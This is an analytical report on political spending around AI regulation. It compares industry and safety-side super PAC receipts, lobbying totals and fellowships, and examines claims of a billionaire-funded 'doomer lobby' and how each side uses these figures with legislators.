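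The Citation Needed tracker may make a small version of this mistake. It puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million, with $75.1 million for the lead committee, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. The donors it names gave about $75.9 million, which leaves $5 million unexplained. The lead committee transferred money to Think Big in amounts of $5 million, and the investor Ron Conway gave the network $500,000. One such transfer plus Conway's donation would equal Think Big's $5.5 million exactly. If so, the network's outside income was about $77 million on the October figures.

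Leading the Future said its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, but the lead committee's own filing shows $50.3 million. Some of the difference could be pledges, or money held by Build American AI, whose accounts don't show donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later described the super PAC as funded by $125 million, though the FEC filings show only about three-fifths of that.

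By late November, the network had made $37.3 million in independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million opposing Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York.

The same tracker shows no cash remaining, which can't be right. The lead committee alone had $23.8 million in mid-October, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put Leading the Future's balance at just over $20 million after the election.

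The records have gaps even where the donors are known. Late in the campaign, the network created a committee called Building the Future to support candidates who favour data centres. Transformer lists $2.51 million in spending by the committee but no receipts, because its receipt figures stop on 30 September. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

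### Meta's state committees

Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections, since states were passing most of the AI laws. Most of the committees' money falls outside the FEC's records. When Meta launched one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September 2025, a spokesperson said the company was investing "tens of millions" of dollars (Axios, *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, 2025).

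Meta names three other committees on its website: Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow, and Mobilising Economic Transformation Across California. In June 2026 an online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed $45 million for the first committee and $20 million for the California one, and called both dormant. It counted only $1.9 million spent by Meta's committees, which were active in Texas and Illinois.

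The $65 million is therefore the amount available, and most of it may not have been spent. Without later figures, adding it to the industry's midterm spending could overstate the total. Even unspent, the money may have affected politicians who knew about it. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who began giving to candidates open to AI regulation, told Curi that he feared a rich opponent would keep politicians quiet. He was talking about Leading the Future, but the same reasoning applies to Meta's unspent money.

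### Public First

Public First is the main safety-aligned election network. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, founded it to support stricter rules. It consists of a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs.

| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC | Independent expenditures by 1–2 December |
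|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Democratic races) | $20.74m | $15.40m | $4.05m | $18.49m |
| Defending Our Values PAC (Republican races) | $8.41m | $7.94m | $0.30m | $7.88m |
| Public First (both parties) | $4.91m | $1.00m | – | $0 |

The figures for the Democratic arm, the Republican arm and the third committee come from Transformer, with those for the Republican arm taken from its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The nonprofit appears in the filings under slightly different names, and the table combines those entries.

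The first column adds up to $34.06 million, but $4.35 million of that moved from one super PAC to the other two. Taking it out leaves $29.71 million:

20.74 + 8.41 + 4.91 − (4.05 + 0.30) = 29.71

Public First Action supplied $24.34 million of this, or 82 percent, and it doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's super PACs are far more open about their funding, since four named people gave almost all of it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized the lack of disclosure in April, when the sum was only $5.5 million, and noted that Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement seemed "pretty standard".

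People who work at Anthropic gave much of the money that came from named donors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and the researcher Peter Lofgren gave $999,900. They and four colleagues gave $3.15 million of the $3.91 million that the committee received from individuals. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave smaller amounts.

Before Transformer reported the restriction on Anthropic's own $40 million, the press, including Transformer, had assumed that the company was paying for election advertisements. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected this mistake, which made the network look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future.

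Despite the restriction, Anthropic's money may still affect elections indirectly. Tax rules generally require a 501(c)(4) to keep campaign activity below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it can give nearly $40 million from other donors to super PACs and stay within that limit. The gift also frees other donors' money for elections. Public records do not show whether the group planned this.

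Anthropic's share of the nonprofit's income is also uncertain. Public First Action told Axios at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Scripps News wrote that half of its donations came from Anthropic. But Anthropic had given only $20 million by June, which was at most a quarter of the total. Adding its July gift to both Anthropic's donations and the total brings the share to about 40 percent. Scripps seems to have compared Anthropic's donations through July with the total raised by June.

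Public First is only part of the safety side in elections. Curi reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October. That total includes Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers that had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Together with Public First's $29.7 million, this comes to $41.4 million, and direct gifts to candidates could account for the rest of the $48 million.

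### Who spent more on the midterms?

FEC records show that Leading the Future made $37.3 million in independent expenditures and Public First made $26.4 million, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* gives $36 million and $25.6 million for late October, the same ratio.

A broader count reverses the order. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports over $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself. It exceeds the group's independent expenditures on record by over $36 million, which must have gone to something else, such as issue advertisements, state races or running costs.

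Leading the Future's $54 million is easier to check. The network raised about $77 million and had just over $20 million left, so it must have spent roughly $56 million. Some of the $17 million missing from its independent expenditures went to state races, which the FEC doesn't track. Bloomberg reports that the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

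Most of the federal money went to primaries. Sledge calculated in The Intercept that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First, though press reports give $15 million. If the lower figure is right, Public First put about half of its independent expenditures into the Bores race and spent 1.6 times as much there as Leading the Future.

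Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic in the industry, so it would count much of Public First's money as industry money. It reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. The centre may have reached that figure by adding Leading the Future's $77 million, Meta's $65 million and Anthropic's $40 million, which total $182 million.

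The centre counts Anthropic this way because it objects to a few very rich companies and people having so much say over their own regulation, whatever rules they ask for. That makes $180 million a reasonable measure of AI wealth in politics but a poor measure of opposition to safety rules, because it includes money given to promote them.

### The channels compared

The table counts Public First on the safety side and leaves out Guardrails Alliance. "Industry" includes Leading the Future's individual donors. The first row repeats the federal lobbying figures for comparison.

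| Channel | Industry | Safety side | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, 2025 | $87.4m | $1.8m | 2% |
| State lobbying | No total for any one bill | No total for any one bill | Unknown |
| EU lobbying, 2025 count | €151m | Budgets only | Unknown |
| Research and policy grants | Google $20m, OpenAI $50m (examples) | RAND over $15m, Georgetown $55m (examples) | Unknown |
| Issue advertising and public education | $10m announced by Build American AI | $40m given by Anthropic | Unknown |
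| Super PAC receipts, to autumn 2026 | $77m | $30m | 28% |
| The same, with Meta's state committees | $142m | $30m | 17% |
| Independent expenditures in federal races | $37.3m | $26.4m | 41% |
| Each network's total midterm spending | at least $54m | over $63m | about 54% |

The safety side's share is smallest in federal lobbying and largest in total midterm spending, though the midterm share depends on Public First's own figure. The safety side's share of grants could be even larger, but nobody has a full count of what companies give. If Public First is counted as industry money, as the Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's gifts, Guardrails Alliance becomes the largest safety group in the election figures.

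## Is there a billionaire-funded "doomer lobby"?

A few very rich donors pay for much of the AI safety movement, and hardly anyone denies it. "Doomer" is a pejorative for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who speak of a "doomer lobby" usually also claim that the donors work through many groups that only look independent, and some add that the donors expect to profit from the rules they want. Most of the evidence concerns money that lobbying reports leave out, such as funding for a fellowship that puts AI specialists in congressional offices.

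### The Horizon fellowships

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), published in Politico that October, brought the fellowship to wide attention. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" this nonprofit in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By comparison, the AI safety nonprofits with known figures reported a total of about $1.8 million in federal lobbying in 2025.

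Horizon selects and trains people who know about AI or biosecurity, and pays them while they work in a host office. The office can ask to keep them for another year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such salaries, so the office gets a specialist for free. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that the fellows would help draft legislation and teach members and colleagues about technology.

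In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies that build advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. None of this counts as lobbying, because a fellow who argues for a bill inside a senator's office does so as one of the senator's staff and has no client.

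Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He thought congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants particular policies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from. He asked people to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only seemed independent.

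Other critics worried more about what the fellows might say. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, privacy and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress has little patience for technology and might legislate on AI only once.

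Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even when Horizon's founders were Open Philanthropy consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the programme has no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and does not steer fellows to particular offices. Both men noted that other organisations, such as TechCongress, also fund fellows. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

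A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 fits these answers less well. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. That wording later disappeared from Horizon's page about the programme. This is weak evidence of a filter, since a programme can welcome people who share an interest without turning others away.

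Bordelon showed where the fellows worked, but not that any of them had changed a bill. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow. However, a senator's office would be unlikely to tell a reporter if someone paid by another organisation had written its bill.

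### How the claim spread

Four days later, Fortune (2023) told its newsletter readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" was an exaggeration, because Horizon listed its fellows' placements on its website and had advertised them on X that August. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed" in the first sentence of its article.

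In February 2024, Politico ran Bordelon's article *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. He traced the money behind the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety to Open Philanthropy and to Lightspeed Grants, which is backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Critics told him that the campaign was a smokescreen that would head off regulation and competition.

Opponents of regulation drew a different conclusion from the claim. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made their case at length around the end of May 2025 in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. "You've got this elaborate network of front organizations," he said, and blamed the ideology of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members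 prioritize AI risk. Sacks named Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, as the funder. He said the network wanted governments to control access to computing power worldwide, and that he was speaking up because many Republicans didn't know who was paying for these ideas.

Sacks made the same accusation on X, where he warned Republicans about "an astroturfed campaign by the 'AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex.'" Astroturfing means passing off an organised campaign as a grassroots one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* (2025). The phrase "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" came from an article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI and their funding.

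*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Sacks had shortened this to the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he argued that "propaganda money" explained the American figure.

The timing makes that doubtful. For about a decade the donors mostly paid for work aimed at universities, AI companies and government. Their effort to reach the general public is recent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If the donors funded a campaign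 about extinction, Americans still seem to worry more about other things. Sacks could answer that he counts warnings about jobs as part of the campaign, but the most prominent warning he had in mind came from Anthropic's chief executive, and people can worry about their jobs without a campaign funded by philanthropists.

The deeplearning.ai letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* makes the narrower complaint that some organisations test messages until they find one that turns the public against AI. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction. The letter credits Weiss-Blatt's newsletter with pointing out a British group's study of which messages raise alarm about AI. That study, which may be the same research as Seismic's, found that the extinction message had largely failed.

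Safety groups have started paying for publicity. The Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration on YouTube, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 got about 8,000.

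The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* (2026) extends the accusation to the Tarbell Center's grants to journalists, which Coefficient Giving helps fund. The figure in the title refers to the centre's average grant per article, and single grants can reach $20,000.

Critics on the left and the right give partly conflicting accounts. Raji complained that the network ignored bias, while Sacks tied the network to an effort to force "woke" values into AI models. Some of the critics Bordelon cited thought the donors wanted to prevent regulation, while Sacks thought they wanted far too much of it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, goes further and treats talk of future catastrophe as the industry's own defence against regulation. He argues that cigarette companies sowed doubt about the evidence against their product, whereas AI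 companies flood the debate with possible future risks. The accounts agree mainly that a few leading AI companies would benefit.

### Who pays, and how much?

The claim that billionaires fund the groups is largely true. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in 2022. It has also provided almost all the funding for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, including the founding gift and a second grant of $42 million in 2021. Weiss-Blatt lists Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried as the major donors, and considers Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and he was later convicted of stealing from its customers. Some of the newer money comes from other sources, such as Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action.

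The sums are large too, and they are growing. One of the articles on Weiss-Blatt's own list has half a billion dollars in its title. By May 2025 the All-In hosts were citing her work for a figure of $1.6 billion, and Roytburg later gave it as more than $1 billion. These are totals over many years. Figures for four funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which comes from within the movement, suggest that a single year's giving could soon match them:

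| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |

The 2026 column adds up to $1.7 billion, though the bulletin warns that some money may appear in more than one row. The last row lists a foundation tied to OpenAI that expects to become one of the safety movement's larger funders, so the movement and the industry are not fully separate.

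Very little of this money pays for registered lobbyists. The nonprofits' known federal lobbying in 2025 came to less than half a percent of what Coefficient Giving alone gave to AI safety that year. The rest pays for work such as laboratory research, fellowships, training and policy papers. Critics are right to count the part meant to influence government, but the whole sum is not a lobbying budget.

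Future funding may be much larger. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026) estimates that well over $100 billion in shares pledged to charity could become available when OpenAI and Anthropic go public. It predicts that much of that will pass through a few organisations close to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving and Longview. This forecast depends on share prices and on what the new donors decide to do.

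### Do the groups act in concert?

On the podcast, Sacks read out takeaways from Weiss-Blatt's article, which found the same people, talking points and funding source behind many similar names. Weiss-Blatt said in Roytburg's article that the movement is top-down and has no grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, responded there that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister".

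Maps of the movement show who is in it and sometimes who funds them, but not who directs them, so they can't settle this question. One of the movement's own maps, *Map of AI Safety v2*, sorts its entries into 16 categories, including blogs, podcasts, newsletters and career support as well as advocacy. A comment under the post points out that Weiss-Blatt's newsletter had used the map. A directory like this makes a movement look big because a one-person blog gets an entry just as a think tank does.

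A grant is better evidence of coordination. Weiss-Blatt reported in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000. The stated purpose included "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. So at least one funder has paid to make the groups' messages more alike, though the grant doesn't show how far this succeeded.

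In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to look for coordination among nonprofits. It sent them to Encode and six others, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and several groups had criticised the company's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. But the restructuring was public, and groups that distrust OpenAI could have objected to it without consulting one another.

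The groups also disagree about what they want, including whether to stop the technology, and front organisations would presumably agree on that. The Center for AI Policy asked for licences, while Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for much milder measures. Some groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence. Mowshowitz says that neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic wants a pause, and that many people who fear extinction think Anthropic has sold out.

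Raji's description seems more accurate than Sacks's. She told Bordelon that the effective altruists were organised, like-minded and "much more coordinated" than the loose alliance of civil rights and consumer groups on her own side. That describes an effective political movement with shared donors. A front hides who controls it, whereas Open Philanthropy published its grants. The accusation of secrecy fits Public First Action better, because it doesn't name its donors.

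### Do donors decide what the groups say?

Grantees deny that funders control their work. RAND's spokesperson told Bordelon that strict rules stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and the Georgetown centre's spokesperson said it chooses its own projects and recommendations. Levine said Open Philanthropy also funds people who don't share its worries about catastrophe.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, disagreed. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico feature from around the end of 2023, she said her superiors pressed staff to focus on catastrophic biological risks so that Open Philanthropy would keep giving. The centre replied that this work "long predated" its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016. Both could be true if the centre already did the work and then did more of it because a donor liked it.

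A donor also doesn't need to give instructions if it can choose people who already agree with it. The two grants RAND received in 2023 were for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Bordelon describes him as a luminary among effective altruists, so the donor had a fair idea of what he would do with the money.

That spring, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. The same month, RAND received its first grant of the year, $5.5 million for AI. Alstott was already circulating the plan by 19 April, so the grant probably didn't pay for it, but it did support an institution where people held such views.

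The Dossier's polemic makes the same argument about the Tarbell Center. Tarbell says donors have no say in the journalism, an independent panel scores the applications, and its staff never see a story before publication. The Dossier answers that whoever picks the stories to fund has already shaped the coverage. This is a fair point about any grant programme, including those that AI companies fund. It doesn't show that the resulting stories are wrong, and the author concedes there are no written orders to reporters.

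People don't always agree with the groups that pay them, either. Hank Green, whose YouTube channel SciShow made an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

### Do the donors stand to gain?

Both of the movement's best-known donors were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and the Inquirer lists Tallinn as an early investor. Personal ties were also close in 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. Matheny had just joined the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its long-term benefit to society.

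Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go "entirely" into his philanthropy, and Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. If Moskovitz keeps his word, Anthropic's success won't make him richer, but it will give his philanthropy more to spend. That is still a conflict of interest, because the philanthropy's staff might hesitate to back rules that would shrink their future budget.

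The links to OpenAI matter less. Open Philanthropy received no shares for its $30 million grant in 2017. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, but that gave Altman's side an interest in Moskovitz's success, not the other way round.

Safety rules would raise the value of the donors' shares only if the rules protected leading companies from competition. Critics of licensing expect that to happen, but Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. In June 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said he opposed licences because they looked "like picking winners", which doesn't fit a plan to profit from them. Some of the movement's other demands would be worse for investors. Mowshowitz writes that a pause would damage or destroy Anthropic.

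The more believable worry is that the ties make safety groups too gentle with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that advocates aren't trying to help AI companies by raising the alarm, but he sees a real risk that many advocates are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would badly hurt them. The closure of the Center for AI Policy would fit this worry, but its donors may have thought it was badly run.

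If Pirate Wires is right about the coming share sales, more of the movement's money will come from people who got rich at AI companies. These donors will have an interest in their employers' success, at least until they sell their shares. But Pirate Wires also reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down.

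### Billionaires on the other side

Defenders of the safety groups most often complain that the coverage leaves out industry spending. Bordelon's October 2023 article details Open Philanthropy's grants, but neither it nor Roytburg's article gives a total for industry lobbying. The Technoskeptic objected that Politico's "doomsayers" story had looked at the $9.50 side of an argument and ignored the $2,000 side. That ratio relies on the misread $957 million figure, but better numbers still support the complaint, since the five Big Tech companies reported spending about 45 times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as the safety nonprofits did. Mowshowitz made a similar point in reply to Sacks, naming Meta and Andreessen Horowitz as the big spenders.

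Politico covered the other side in a separate article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024). It describes a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Since then, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have become the largest donors to Leading the Future, and Sacks has started his own AI super PAC. If billionaire funding discredits a cause, it also discredits opposition to AI rules.

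Critics of the fellowships reasonably respond that lobbying totals measure what people spend to gain access to policymakers, which fellows already have through their jobs. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that the money for AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favour. He may well have been right about fellows and staff, but he was not describing AI lobbying in general.

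Nearly $3 million buys little in a lobbying contest with Meta, but it has a large effect in a legislature where few staffers understand AI and a senator may have only one person to ask about it. The safety side can therefore have an advantage in some of the most important offices even when it is outmatched 45 to 1 in lobbying.

Others have this kind of access too. Venkatasubramanian compared the fellowships to the network that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt built in Washington, and called it "the same playbook". ABC News reported in 2024 that AI companies also present their lobbying as education for Congress. Nobody has published a count of company-funded fellows and advisers to compare with Horizon's, so it's unclear how uneven this access still is. Stretton's proposed rule, that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants particular policies, would be sensible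 if Congress applied it to every funder.

### Motives and arguments

Knowing who funds a group gives people a reason to check its work and sometimes shows them what to check. It is weaker evidence of what the group's members believe. Representative Ted Lieu was unsure that AI posed threats on the scale the Future of Life Institute described, but he said of people in the industry who warn of them, "I believe that they believe what they're saying". Moskovitz's behaviour also looks sincere. He stepped down as Asana's chief executive partly to focus on philanthropy and AI safety, as he discussed in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* (2025).

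Funding is even weaker evidence of whether an argument is sound. Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". Sacks himself accepted on the podcast that there is some risk of a superintelligence beyond human control, but thought China winning the AI race was the greater danger. His career as a technology investor doesn't determine whether he is right.

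Funding matters when people judge a claim by how much they trust its source or how many supporters it has. Suppose twenty groups tell a senator that AI could cause a catastrophe, and one donor funds them all. The senator has learned less than if twenty groups with different funders had reached the same view separately, because the donor may have picked them for their opinions. The same is true of twenty trade associations that Meta helps to fund. Funding also matters for a forecast that rests on an expert's judgement, because readers can't easily check the reasoning.

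Readers can check a published study. When researchers funded by Open Philanthropy suggested in one that chatbots could help people develop biological weapons, Raji said that anyone could find the same information through Google. If she was right, the study had a serious flaw regardless of who paid for it.

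## How do the two sides use the figures with legislators?

AI safety groups mostly use spending figures to argue that Congress hears too much from companies. Their opponents more often name the safety groups' donors to argue that Congress should trust those groups less.

### The appeal for balance

Before it closed, the Center for AI Policy made the safety side's argument on its website. It wrote that OpenAI had spent $380,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.13 million in 2024, and that Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main backers, had spent nearly $20 million over the two years and given more than $1.5 million through its political action committee. The Center argued that people working on safety had far less money, so the voices in policy discussions needed to be "more balanced than the current spending on lobbying".

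The centre accepted that industry should have a say in regulation, because companies know the technology and can point out rules that would burden the wrong software. It objected to companies that lobby against every mandatory safeguard instead of trying to improve them.

The page's 2023 figure for OpenAI, $380,000, is probably about $120,000 too high because it counts fees to outside firms twice. Its 2024 figure, $1.13 million, is well below the $1.76 million that OpenAI reported for the full year, presumably because the page was published before the last report came in. The page says spending more than tripled, but by its own figures, 2024 spending was 2.97 times the 2023 level. With both figures corrected, spending rose almost sevenfold, though OpenAI only began lobbying in November 2023, so any growth rate from that year is inflated.

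Microsoft is an awkward example too. The centre admitted that it couldn't tell how much of the company's lobbying was about AI. It accused Big Tech of opposing all mandatory safeguards but cited no bill that Microsoft had opposed, and Microsoft's president had called for a licensing regime much like the centre's own. The page omits the centre's spending, which was about $310,000 in 2024. Including that figure would have let readers compare it with OpenAI's spending, which was a little under six times as much.

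*Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion article in Common Dreams from the summer of 2026, used newer figures to press Democratic leaders to stand up to the AI companies. It correctly gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals for the first half of the year. It also said that technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, had retained 234 lobbyists for AI policy, or about one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Congress has 535 voting members, so the ratio should be about one for every 2.3. The article put Leading the Future's fundraising at $140 million, although its super PACs had reported just over half of that.

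The article counts Anthropic's lobbying as part of the effort to get "Big AI" its way, even though Anthropic had given $20 million that February to a group that campaigns for stronger oversight. The Campaign Legal Center compares AI companies with the cryptocurrency, oil and drug industries, and it avoids part of this problem because it objects to the companies' influence whatever rules they want. But it describes all of the $180 million in its count as "an open effort to elect candidates", although Anthropic barred the oversight group from using its gifts to influence federal elections.

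### "All of the money"

In October 2026, Brendan Steinhauser told POGO that officials were in an interesting position because "all of the money is on the side of no ...", while the American people were demanding regulation and accountability. He was counting companies' spending on lobbying, public relations and political donations.

The claim is wrong about elections, where neither side had all of the money. A week earlier, Curi had reported that safety groups and individual donors, including a researcher at OpenAI, had spent $48 million on that year's races. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by then and had reported no new donations in the third quarter. The two sums aren't quite comparable, since the $48 million includes gifts from individuals and the $28.4 million leaves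 out Meta's committees.

Hashim and Irwin list more safety money from that week: $1.65 million in new donations to Guardrails Alliance, $4 million in spending announced by a new group called Tomorrow Together, and $3 million from Public First to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

Steinhauser is closer to the truth about federal lobbying, where the safety nonprofits' share was about 2 percent in 2025. Even there, "all" is accurate only if every company opposes regulation, and POGO's own article says that some favour more oversight. Anthropic accounted for $2.11 million, or 36 percent, of the $5.79 million that the three companies in the article reported for the quarter. According to Infobae, Anthropic lobbied on issues including AI provisions in a child safety bill and a proposal to make data centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. Some of its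 spending may have gone towards getting rules passed.

It's harder to say what the rest of the industry wants. Leading the Future says it seeks a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework" and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Hardly anyone favours undue delay, so it's hard to tell from this which rules the group would accept. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders voice insincere support for regulation because they know what the public thinks, while funding a super PAC that opposes candidates who support it. A better test would be whether the framework puts any duties on developers in return for overriding state laws. Hashim says Leading the Future had backed overriding those laws without an equivalent federal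 standard.

The group's spending doesn't settle the matter either. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

Steinhauser could have said that companies report far more federal lobbying than safety groups do, and that most of the companies oppose strong rules. The first claim is well documented, but to support the second he would need to go through the companies' positions bill by bill.

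### What the other side says

People who speak for the industry rarely dispute how much it spends, but argue that Congress needs to hear from it. In Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to think the government could regulate AI while keeping the people who build it at arm's length. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, partly agreed. He said that governments often don't know what to ask, but that campaign finance and the revolving door between government and industry had destroyed the trust that cooperation needs. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, answered that officials should collect information from AI companies without letting them write the rules.

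Leamer's argument is a good reason for Congress to ask companies what they know, but it does little to justify super PACs, including the one affiliated with his group, because election advertisements don't teach legislators anything about how AI works.

The industry's more aggressive argument is about the other side's motives. The best-known version is David Sacks's description of safety groups as fronts for a few donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI figures and tech investors also call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of seeking rules that would favour Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, went further and blamed "doomer" rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the suspect's name had posted about a book on AI and extinction. That may be evidence about the suspect,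 but it isn't evidence about who funds the safety groups or whether their bills are good.

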